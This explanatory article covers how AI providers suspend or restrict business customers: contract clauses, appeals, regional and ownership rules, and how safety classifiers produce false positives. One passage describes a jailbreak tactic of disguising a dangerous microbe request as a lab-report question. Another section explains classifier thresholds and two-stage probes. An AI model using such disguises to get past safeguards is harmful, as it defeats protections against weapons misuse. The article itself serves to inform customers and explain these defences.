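# When an AI provider suspends a business customer: wrongful flags, appeals and remedies

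## How businesses get access to AI models, and how they can lose it

Most businesses that use advanced AI reach the model over the internet and have no copy of their own. The model runs on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. A model offered this way is called a *hosted model*, and the company that runs it and sells access is the *provider*. The best-known providers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini.

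Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can cut off access. It can refuse a single question, lock out one employee, suspend a company or withdraw a model from all its customers. Providers do this to keep people from using AI for fraud, hacking or weapons, and to obey the law. The contract includes a *usage policy*, which sets out what customers may do with the models. Providers also make mistakes, and a business that relies on a hosted model for its daily work can lose a lot before anyone corrects them.

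### The routes to a hosted model

The simplest option for a business is to buy seats. A seat is one employee's login to a finished product. The product may be a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, in which the model reads and writes code.

A business that wants AI in its own software buys access through an API (application programming interface), which lets its programs send requests to the model. Each request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer's account. A shop's website, for example, can send a visitor's question to the model and display the answer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to build products like this and make them responsible for all activity under their account. A company can therefore lose access because of something a visitor typed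 into its website.

Cloud companies resell many of the same models, and two offers with similar names can differ in who operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes two ways that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells Claude. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model on its own infrastructure, sets the quotas and bills the customer. In Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic runs the model. A customer who signs up for the second gets a new Anthropic account and accepts Anthropic's terms and usage policy, even if it already buys from Anthropic directly. The two accounts are separate, but Anthropic applies the same rules to both.

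Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, does not share customers' requests with OpenAI, and looks for abuse with its own systems and staff. If it detects severe or recurring abuse, it may slow down or suspend the customer's account. Customers who buy through a cloud company are still bound by the model developer's rules. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may automatically check for breaches of its own terms and the model developers' terms. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a model may also come with a licence agreement from its seller.

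### What one organisation account holds

An *organisation account* holds a business customer's users, keys, settings and billing. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains that a customer can divide its API account into workspaces, up to 100 by default. A company might use them to separate its live product from its experiments, or one department from another. Each workspace can have its own members, keys and spending limit, while billing and overall administration stay central. Each person in the account has one of five roles listed in Anthropic's *Admin API*. Ordinary users can try out the models, and a second group can also use Claude Code. Developers manage API keys, billing staff manage payment, and administrators can do all of this.

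A business can also lose access through its own account setup, without any decision by the provider. An API key may belong to a workspace, a person, or a service account, which is an identity for a piece of software. When an administrator removes a departing employee, workspace keys keep working but the employee's personal keys stop. Any product that runs on one of those personal keys then fails without warning, which can look just like a suspension to the people who depend on it. Checking for this first can prevent an unnecessary appeal.

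Chat seats and API keys belong to separate organisation accounts, even when one company pays for both. A company can link these accounts under a "parent organisation" (Anthropic, *Important considerations before enabling single sign-on (SSO) and JIT/SCIM provisioning*) so that staff sign in to both in the same way, but each account keeps its own billing. Anthropic also seems to pause each account separately. Its help page on appeals describes a user whose own account is in good standing but who belongs to an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity. The login screen lists each paused organisation separately.

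Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the entire API account, so one careless user counts against everyone else in the organisation. OpenAI lets customers attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing who they are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this to reduce the chance that one person's misuse disrupts the whole organisation.

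### Classifiers, false positives and jailbreaks

Suppose an office worker pastes blood test results into a chat assistant and asks what the numbers mean. Before the answer appears, a smaller automated system called a *classifier* checks whether the request or the answer breaks the rules. If the classifier mistakes the blood test for dangerous biology and intervenes, the result is a *false positive*, a harmless request wrongly flagged as harmful.

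This happened to users of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic had expected it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about lab results, because it feared that Fable 5 could help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a *safety margin*, and it narrowed that margin in August 2026.

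A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, someone who wants help growing a dangerous microbe might word the request as a question about a patient's lab report to try to get it past the classifier. Because of such disguises, a provider cannot allow every request that looks medical. A wider safety margin flags more disguised requests, but also more harmless ones, such as an office worker's question about a blood test.

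### From a blocked request to a withdrawn model

The published rules of the large providers add up to a scale of restrictions, here from the mildest to the most severe.

| Restriction | Who decides | What stops working | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | A classifier | One answer | Often the customer, by rewording the request or trying another model |
| Fallback | A classifier, within settings that the customer controls | The stronger model's answer; a less capable model replies instead | The user, by switching back, though the same text may trigger it again |
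| Warning | The provider | Nothing yet | The provider, if the customer asks for a review |
| Suspended user | The provider | One employee's login, or one end user's access through the customer's product | Usually the provider, on appeal |
| Suspended organisation | The provider, or the cloud company that operates the service | All access for the organisation, or its access to one model | The company that imposed it |
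| Terminated contract | The provider or the customer | All access under the contract | Both parties, through a new agreement |
| Withdrawn model | The provider, sometimes under government orders | One model, for every customer | The provider, once any government order allows it |

Some interventions are milder than a block. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company can give the model extra instructions when a classifier detects, for example, a possible attempt to produce spam. These instructions steer the answer without stopping it. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and the user notices only a delay.

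A blocked request is harder to notice on Anthropic's API than in a chat window. *Refusals and fallback* shows that the customer's software receives a normal, successful response with the word "refusal" in one of its fields, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it. The response usually includes a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. For four of the five named categories, Anthropic acknowledges that benign or beneficial work can also trigger the classifier.

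Anthropic's own apps often send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called a *fallback*. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. On the API, fallback stays off until the customer configures it, so a flagged request that would get an answer in Anthropic's apps may get none in the customer's product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't write can trigger them.

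According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly crosses a high risk threshold while using GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI explains elsewhere that a warning does not by itself mean a suspension, and that the customer can contest it through a link in the email.

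"Suspended user" can mean an employee whose own login the provider has disabled, and who can appeal, or a member of the public who uses the customer's product and has no account with the provider. OpenAI can block the second kind of user through the safety identifier, which it currently does for suspicious biological or chemical activity. It states in its documentation that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". For hacking, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* instead provide for a temporary loss of access after warnings and human review, and support staff can restore access within the seven-day period. A block on one end user can therefore last longer than a restriction on the whole organisation, because the organisation can appeal and the end user may not be able to.

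If a customer sends no identifiers for its end users, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation over suspected hacking, because it cannot tell one user from another. Anthropic may suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users has broken the usage policy. It may also do so over an unpaid bill or an attack on its systems, so a suspension does not always mean that Anthropic suspects the customer of wrongdoing. Google suspends individual projects, each a container for one piece of work in its cloud. According to an older Google help page, the company emails the project owner at the address used to create the project, but may suspend without advance warning in a security emergency. If that address belongs to someone who has since left, the customer may not learn of the problem until its software stops. The best-known case of a suspended organisation is the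 company Belo, whose staff Anthropic locked out of Claude.

A *suspension* blocks access until the provider lifts it, while *termination* ends the contract. Anthropic's terms allow either side to terminate without giving a reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Providers also use the terms "ban" and "closure", which don't clearly fit either definition. For example, OpenAI describes a closure as permanent but accepts requests to review it, without promising to restore the account.

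Customers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Fable 5 was unavailable for a time because of US export restrictions and later returned, according to AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*.

### A misread request, a misjudged customer, a misjudged model

People tend to describe all of these events as "getting banned by mistake", which runs together three errors with different causes and different cures.

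A filter misreads a request when it mistakes harmless text for harmful text, as with the blood test. In a post for its public-sector customers, AWS concedes that these safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as that of police analysts reviewing threatening messages. The error is about the text and implies no finding about the person. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* likewise says that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. Rewording the request or trying another model may solve the problem.

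A provider can misjudge what a customer is doing. In *Project suspended for "Abuse Policy Violation" due to n8n testing loop*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company said its appointment-booking chatbot fell into a loop during testing and sent Google's Gemini service a flood of requests. Google suspended the project for abuse. We have only the customer's side, and a sudden flood of automated requests is a fair reason to stop an account while somebody investigates. But if the company's description is accurate, the requests were real and no filter misread any text; Google mistook a software bug for abuse.

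A business whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers a classifier accumulates flags that can lead to a warning and then a suspension. Anthropic also summarises separate interactions to find behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate, so a customer can come under suspicion even if no single request is alarming. A customer Anthropic has misjudged might also see more false positives, because the company considers "account trust signals" when it refines its filters, though it does not publish how much weight these signals carry.

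Human reviewers are the usual safeguard against this build-up. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that its detection of abuse may become less accurate. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed moving this review to the customer's own staff, who would receive automated flags and could confirm real misuse or clear a false positive. Clicking a feedback button does not replace a review. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down on a response helps to improve its systems but does not immediately remove checks on the account, and that the customer has to contact support for that.

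A government misjudges a model when it restricts the model because of a danger that the model does not pose or that existing safeguards already contain. Whether that happened with Fable 5 depends on the evidence about the model, not on a customer's clean record. An ordinary appeal does not help either, because nobody has accused the customer of anything and the provider may not be free to restore the model.

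## What the contract allows the provider to do

A provider can suspend a customer by mistake without breaching its contract. Anthropic's standard business terms require only a reasonable belief that the customer broke the rules, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's terms set a somewhat stricter test. Anthropic can also cut off customers who haven't misused its services, for instance because of who owns them or what they sell.

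### Which documents apply

Employees of the same company can be under different contracts without knowing it. Anthropic's commercial terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans, including Claude Code when staff use it through any of these. Its consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans. A firm that reimburses its developers for their own Pro subscriptions therefore cannot rely on the commercial terms if Anthropic suspends one of those accounts.

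Under clause D.2 of Anthropic's Commercial Terms, a customer must follow the usage policy, the Supported Regions Policy (the list of countries where Anthropic offers its services) and the terms for particular products. It must also answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the models.

OpenAI's business customers also have a main agreement, plus a set of policies and a web page of extra terms for individual products. That page, *Service terms* (2026), was last updated on 13 November 2026 and prevails wherever it conflicts with the main agreement. Under these terms, OpenAI does not promise that beta services will run without interruption. It may also remove a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for a particular job, at any time and without notice.

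The provider can change the rules during the contract. Anthropic can update its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately when the law changes, but not retroactively. It emails customers when it revises the terms or the policies attached to them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for example, appeared on 8 October, and the new policy took effect on 12 November. Most of the changes clarified existing rules.

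A business can break some of those rules without intending any misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has special requirements for uses that can affect a person's health, legal rights or finances. If a lender uses Claude to approve or refuse loans, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before the lender acts on it. The lender must also tell the applicant that it used AI. If it drops the human review to save time, it has broken the policy and given Anthropic a ground for suspension, even if its lending is fair.

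### When the provider may suspend

Clause I.3 of the Commercial Terms lets Anthropic suspend all or part of its services if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer or any of the customer's users is breaking the rules. Anthropic's belief must be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. Suppose a veterinary supplier's software sends hundreds of questions about animal diseases, a classifier flags them, and a reviewer concludes that somebody is researching a biological weapon. Suspending the supplier complies with the contract if that conclusion was reasonable on the evidence at the time, even if a phone call to the supplier would have shown it was wrong.

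The Usage Policy sets an even lower threshold, under which Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or terminate a customer if it merely suspects that the customer "may have violated" the policy. The difference matters most for termination, because the main terms let Anthropic end a contract for a material breach only after 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach. A customer terminated at once, on suspicion alone, could point to that clause. A wrongly flagged business can also quote the Usage Policy's statement that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

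OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025) uses a different test. OpenAI may suspend a customer if the law requires it, if the customer "violates the Agreement or OpenAI Policies", or if it needs to stop what it calls a security emergency. These grounds don't depend on what OpenAI believes, so read literally, the agreement gives OpenAI no right to suspend a customer over a policy breach that never happened. In practice this may help the customer very little, since OpenAI first decides whether a breach occurred and the customer has no access while the two sides argue. It could matter more in a later legal dispute.

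When one user causes the problem, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend or close that user's account, and may do so itself if the customer does not act promptly. This is probably the most valuable provision in either contract for a company with thousands of users. However, OpenAI does not have to try this before suspending everyone, and the customer is responsible for whatever its users do. Anthropic's suspension clause has no such intermediate step, although Anthropic can choose to suspend only part of the service.

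OpenAI also agrees to make reasonable efforts to "narrowly tailor" a suspension to what is needed, but only in a security emergency. A wrongly flagged business is more likely to be accused of breaking a policy, and the agreement sets no such limit on suspensions for that reason.

OpenAI will make reasonable efforts to notify the customer before suspending it, but may skip the warning where that is reasonably necessary. Anthropic will make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but doesn't commit to giving it in advance. Neither company promises to explain what the customer did wrong. Anthropic must, however, describe the breach when it gives notice to terminate a contract for one, so a customer facing termination is entitled to a fuller explanation than one that has been suspended.

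Providers have decent reasons to suspend an account without warning and explain little. A warning gives a hacker time to finish, and a detailed explanation can teach a fraudster which signs to hide. These reasons are much weaker when the customer is an established company with a named contact and years of paid invoices, but the standard terms don't distinguish such customers from others.

Both suspension clauses are also written for a customer that has something to fix. Anthropic will try to restore access after the cause of the suspension "is cured, where curable". OpenAI will cooperate to restore it promptly once it has verified that the customer "has resolved the condition requiring suspension". A customer that did nothing wrong has to persuade the provider instead that there was no violation. Neither clause gives it a procedure or a deadline for doing so, or limits how long a suspension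 can last.

| | Anthropic, Commercial Terms | OpenAI, Services Agreement (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a breach of the rules | Anthropic reasonably believes or determines that there is one | The customer violates the agreement or a policy |
| Other grounds for suspension | Legal prohibition, risk to the service, higher costs, loss of a vendor, unpaid bills | Legal requirement, security emergency, unpaid bills |
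| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, with no promise of advance notice | Reasonable efforts to give it in advance, with exceptions |
| Scope | All or part of the service | OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend one user; narrow tailoring in security emergencies |
| Right to cure before suspension | None | None, apart from the chance to deal with a single user if OpenAI asks |
| Duty to restore | Reasonable efforts, once the cause is cured | Reasonable efforts to cooperate, once OpenAI verifies that the customer has resolved the cause |
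| Termination without a reason | On 30 days' notice | No such right |
| Termination for breach | After 30 days without a cure | After 30 days without a cure |

Customers who buy models through a cloud company are also bound by that company's general terms, which cover servers and storage as well as AI. In 2025, the three largest cloud companies had different terms for suspension. Google Cloud would ask a customer to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy and could suspend the customer if the breach was not corrected within 24 hours, though it could act immediately when a customer's activity threatened its services or other customers. Microsoft promised to suspend its online services only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give reasonable notice unless it saw a need to act immediately. AWS could suspend a customer immediately upon notice, for reasons including a breach or a security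 risk.

Of these, Google's terms gave customers the clearest chance to fix a problem before suspension, but a business could easily miss the 24-hour window if the email arrives on a Friday evening.

### When the provider may end the contract

Anthropic can end a commercial contract without a reason by giving 30 days' notice. It can also end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to serve the customer.

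OpenAI's agreement has no equivalent right to end the contract without a reason. Either side can terminate if the other commits a material breach and does not fix it within 30 days, goes out of business or becomes insolvent. The contract expires at the end of its term if it does not renew automatically or if either side gives notice at least 30 days before renewal. A customer on a two-year order is therefore better protected against early termination with OpenAI than under Anthropic's standard terms.

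In return for that security, the customer also makes a commitment: if an OpenAI order includes a minimum spend, the customer generally cannot cancel it. If the agreement ends early, any unpaid amount is due immediately unless the customer terminated for cause. A business that OpenAI accuses of a serious breach could therefore lose the service and be billed for the rest of the commitment. OpenAI also deletes the customer's content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions, so a company in this position should export what it needs early.

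In an emergency, the suspension clauses matter more than the terms discussed above, because a suspension can take effect the same day and has no fixed end, while termination for breach gives the customer a month to respond.

### Reasons unconnected with anything the customer did

Anthropic may suspend a customer if providing the service "would result in a material increase in the cost" of doing so, so in principle a heavy user could lose access because it had become expensive to serve. Anthropic may also suspend customers when one of its suppliers cuts off something Anthropic needs to run the service.

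OpenAI's agreement has a clause of this kind for intellectual property. If OpenAI expects someone to claim that its service infringes their rights, it will try to get permission or replace the part in question. If neither is commercially practicable, it may terminate the contract and refund any unused prepaid fees.

OpenAI may also change the product. When an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer by email, and the customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination. A customer can easily miss this deadline, particularly if the email goes to an engineer who has never read the contract. This right to terminate does not cover changes to beta features.

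Governments can also force a provider to cut off access. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from the model, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Location and ownership

Anthropic does not serve people located in an unsupported country, such as Russia or China. It also excludes companies registered there and their employees, wherever those employees work. It excludes a company registered in a supported country if people or organisations from an unsupported one hold a controlling stake in it, directly or indirectly.

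Part of this already applied when Russian media reported it in November 2026 as a new ban due to start on the 12th. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found no difference. Anthropic had described the November update as a clarification, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

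The ownership rule dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from restricted countries had been getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic argued that a government such as China's can legally compel a company to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever the company operates. It also feared that such companies would use Claude for distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers.

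OpenAI's products are also unavailable within China (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). Anthropic's ownership rule applies outside China too, so a Singapore company that is majority-owned by a Chinese group is ineligible even if all its employees and servers are in Singapore.

Anthropic prohibits ownership structures that subject a company to control from an unsupported country, and gives ownership of more than 50% as an example. A 40% shareholder from such a country who can appoint most of the board might therefore also make a company ineligible. A business can also become ineligible as soon as its owners sell a majority of the shares to a buyer from an unsupported country, even if its use of Claude doesn't change. Lawyers working on such a sale should check whether it would make the business ineligible.

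The Usage Policy also prohibits giving end users access in breach of the regional rules. A software company that has built Claude into its product must therefore consider where its users are, as well as its own address and shareholders.

### Suspensions after checks of Russian passports

In October 2026, some Claude subscribers complained that Anthropic had blocked them right after they verified their identity with a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes several cases. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is supported. He used Claude for work and personal projects, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it blocked him. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Another user appealed without success, though he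 could still export his data.

Anthropic began introducing identity checks for some users in April 2026. It may require a check when a user wants a particular capability or as part of routine security and compliance work. An outside company, Persona, collects a photo of an identity document and sometimes a live selfie. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), Anthropic can consult Persona's records when it reviews an appeal.

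It is not known whether nationality caused these suspensions. Anthropic's regional policy does not mention citizenship, and Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK reported them. The timing suggests a link, since users said they were blocked immediately after the upload. However, a user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team blamed "a large number of signals" of usage policy violations and said its staff had reviewed them, but did not name the violation. Nobody has established that the letter is genuine. If it is, a passport was at most part of the reason.

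The experiences of Chinese citizens suggest that Anthropic does not simply ban users by nationality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes some users who kept their access after showing a Chinese passport and others who lost it, including one who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November. Anthropic may treat a passport as one clue to where someone lives and weigh it against others, such as signs that the person is hiding their location with a VPN. That would also fit Meduza's finding that the blocks affected people outside Russia who had no residence permit elsewhere.

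That explanation is a guess, however, and the evidence is skewed because people who lose an account are more likely to post about it online than people who pass an identity check. As of 12 November, Anthropic had published no figures on identity checks or account closures.

The complaints came mainly from individual subscribers, whose plans fall under Anthropic's consumer terms, not its commercial ones. But the Usage Policy also forbids using another account to get around a ban, and its examples include "providing access to a person or entity that was previously banned". A company that hires a banned subscriber and gives them a seat could break this rule without knowing about the ban. If a new employee mentions a ban, the company would do well to ask Anthropic before assigning the seat.

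### Competitors and resellers

Anthropic prohibits its commercial customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service". The ban explicitly covers training competing AI models and reselling the service without approval. OpenAI has a narrower ban that, with some exceptions, prohibits customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services.

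Few businesses train rival models, but many sell software that overlaps with something Anthropic offers. A start-up whose coding assistant runs on Claude competes, on a plain reading, with Claude Code. It may not have been a competitor when it signed, because the provider can enter a customer's market later. The Usage Policy also bars customers from training any AI model on Claude's output without permission, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. An insurer that used Claude's answers to train a small in-house system for sorting letters could breach this rule.

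Two events in 2025 showed that Anthropic was willing to cut off companies it saw as rivals or as close to a rival. Windsurf made a coding tool that gave users access to Claude. In June, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf in July and announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again.

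Windsurf's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether five days' notice complied with it. Under its standard terms, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end a contract without a reason. But it provides the service "as available" and promises no particular amount of capacity, so a customer on those terms might have few grounds to challenge a sudden cut in its quota.

At the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking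 and safety evaluations.

Both companies accepted that some testing of a rival's model is legitimate, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had gone beyond that. The public statements do not settle the question. The case suggests that a company evaluating Claude while building something similar should keep the two activities separate and record what each team used.

Customers who buy through an intermediary depend on that company's standing with the provider as well as their own. Some businesses use a model router or gateway, a service that passes their requests on to models from several providers. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required third-party services that give users direct access to its models to go through a review. These services must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits unauthorised resale, including services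 that route requests through consumer subscriptions. A business with unusually cheap access to Claude should find out what kind of account it runs through, because Anthropic could close that account without knowing the business exists.

### What a large buyer can ask for

Small customers generally accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. A large buyer can ask for changes, and the standard terms leave room for them. For example, the parties can amend Anthropic's Commercial Terms in a document that both sign. Anthropic also says it may tailor its use restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Negotiated contracts are rarely public, so nobody outside the companies knows how often providers agree to such changes. A buyer could sensibly start by asking for wording that a competitor already offers to everyone, since the provider cannot easily call it unworkable.

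An Anthropic customer could ask for OpenAI's provision on single users, and customers of both companies could ask to make it compulsory. The provider would then have to give the customer a few hours to disable the person or API key responsible before suspending anything else, except in an emergency. A customer with separate workspaces could ask that suspensions apply only to the affected workspace. OpenAI's promise to keep suspensions narrow would be far more useful if it covered alleged policy breaches as well as security emergencies.

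The customer should also ask for an explanation that names the rule, the dates and the affected keys or users, which the provider could give without revealing how its detection works. The contract should list at least two people to receive the notice, at addresses that will still work if the account is suspended. It should also say what happens if the customer disputes the accusation, such as a review by a person within one working day. It should require the provider to restore access when it finds no violation, as well as when the customer corrects one.

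A time limit would prevent indefinite suspensions. After two weeks, for example, the provider would have to restore access or give formal notice of termination, with reasons and a refund. Any minimum spend should stop accruing during the suspension. The customer should also be able to export its data throughout, a modest request since at least one user in the passport cases could still do so.

The standard 30 days' notice for termination without a reason is short for a company that has built a product on one model. It might ask for six months, or for a fixed term like OpenAI's. If capacity matters, it should ask for a guaranteed amount, because a long notice period does little good if the provider can cut the quota in the meantime. It should also try to remove Anthropic's right to suspend over rising costs, or replace it with a right to propose a new price.

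Companies whose products overlap with the provider's should have the contract describe their product, and reasonable extensions of it, as permitted. Customers should also plan ahead for a merger or an investor's exit. The provider is unlikely to waive its ownership rule, but it might agree to a transition period of a few weeks after a change of control, if the law allows.

Providers will resist any contract term that delays them during an attack, and they cannot promise to keep serving a customer when the law forbids it. A buyer will probably have more success accepting exceptions for both cases and asking for a narrow definition of "emergency".

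The contract should state that it overrides the provider's online terms, including later versions. Otherwise, a conflicting line on OpenAI's Service Terms page, for example, could override a suspension clause that a customer had carefully negotiated.

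## How automated filters flag harmless work

A provider's belief that a customer has broken the rules often starts with a classifier, which scores how harmful each request and answer looks. If a score passes a threshold, the provider flags the request and either blocks it or sends it to a less capable model. An account that collects enough flags may get a warning and then a suspension. Anthropic has published a good deal about the scoring, but no large provider has published much about how it counts flags. That count can determine whether an innocent business keeps its access.

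### From a score to a block

Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are called *constitutional classifiers*. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An example list in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trains the classifier to tell them apart.

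The list of permitted topics matters a great deal to honest customers. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues could reduce false positives by adding harmless topics that a classifier kept blocking to the list and retraining the classifier. This suggests that a filter errs most on harmless work its designers did not think to describe.

The classifier scores the request and keeps scoring while the model writes, so it can stop an answer halfway. A single odd word could briefly raise the score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this by averaging the score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, so that only a sustained run of suspicious text counts as harmful.

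The system works in two stages. A *probe*, a calculation on the main model's internal signals that takes very little compute, screens every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the same exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses the request only if the combined score is too high. The probe can therefore be wrong quite often without inconveniencing users. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of all exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. The system therefore allowed roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe flagged.

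OpenAI described a similar arrangement for biology when it launched GPT-5. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage checks only whether the text is about biology, so a biologist's harmless work would go to the slower second stage almost every time. A user who described their work as diabetes research complained on OpenAI's community forum (*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*) that the Astra model paused for an extra check on every turn and sometimes withheld harmless answers. This is one person's account, but a topic filter would produce this pattern.

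The threshold determines how many harmless requests the filter stops. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within preset limits on false positives. For example, the filter could raise the false-positive rate on ordinary multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point. On single questions the limit was 5%. The researchers left some details of the system out of the paper for security, and the thresholds in Anthropic's current products are not public.

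Anthropic charges customers for some requests even when it blocks them before the model has written anything, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It charges for early blocks by its filters on biology, distillation and the development of frontier AI models, to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says these categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for early blocks in cybersecurity, the remaining category on its list, which implies that the cybersecurity filter has a higher false-positive rate than the others.

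### Why a provider blocks requests it believes are harmless

Requests range from plainly safe to plainly dangerous. If a provider sets its filter's threshold exactly where the danger starts, a small scoring error can let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold on the safe side of that point, and the range between the two is the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a minor jailbreak gets the user only into this range, where the answers are very unlikely to help an attacker.

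A little arithmetic shows why the band can be wide. Let *c* be the harm from blocking a harmless request, *C* the harm from answering a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that a given request is dangerous. Blocking the request does an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and answering it does an average harm of *p* × *C*. Blocking is the better choice whenever

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *C*).

If answering a dangerous request is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Almost all requests near that threshold are harmless. Anthropic has not published numbers of this kind, but it reasons the same way about biology, where it believes a single misuse could be catastrophic.

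The weakness of this reasoning is that the provider estimates both harms, although the customer bears one of them. The harm *c* is small if a block only delays an office worker by ten seconds. It is much larger if the block also counts towards suspending a company, and a provider that ignores this will set its threshold too low.

Intent is also hard to judge in biology. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either job could look much like a request for help with a weapon, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

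Anthropic gave Fable 5's filters a larger safety margin than those of any earlier model. Its alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the filters. Customers in law or accounting benefited, because they got the model sooner and would seldom trigger the filters, but biologists and security engineers had work blocked. Programmers have also been affected since July, because the classifier that Anthropic added after the June 2026 withdrawal flags more harmless coding.

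### How often the filters are wrong

Most published error rates come from Anthropic and concern its own filters. The early rates were high. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype to test whether a filter could resist determined attackers at all. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

The researchers then built a better version that covered only chemical weapons, and ran it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. With a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods produced a higher false-positive rate on Claude.ai, about 1.74%.

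The 2026 trial produced a much lower figure, 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop, measured from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues got by running their own build of the older design on live traffic. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more compute. The researchers took these measurements at different times and on different Claude models, so the comparisons are rough.

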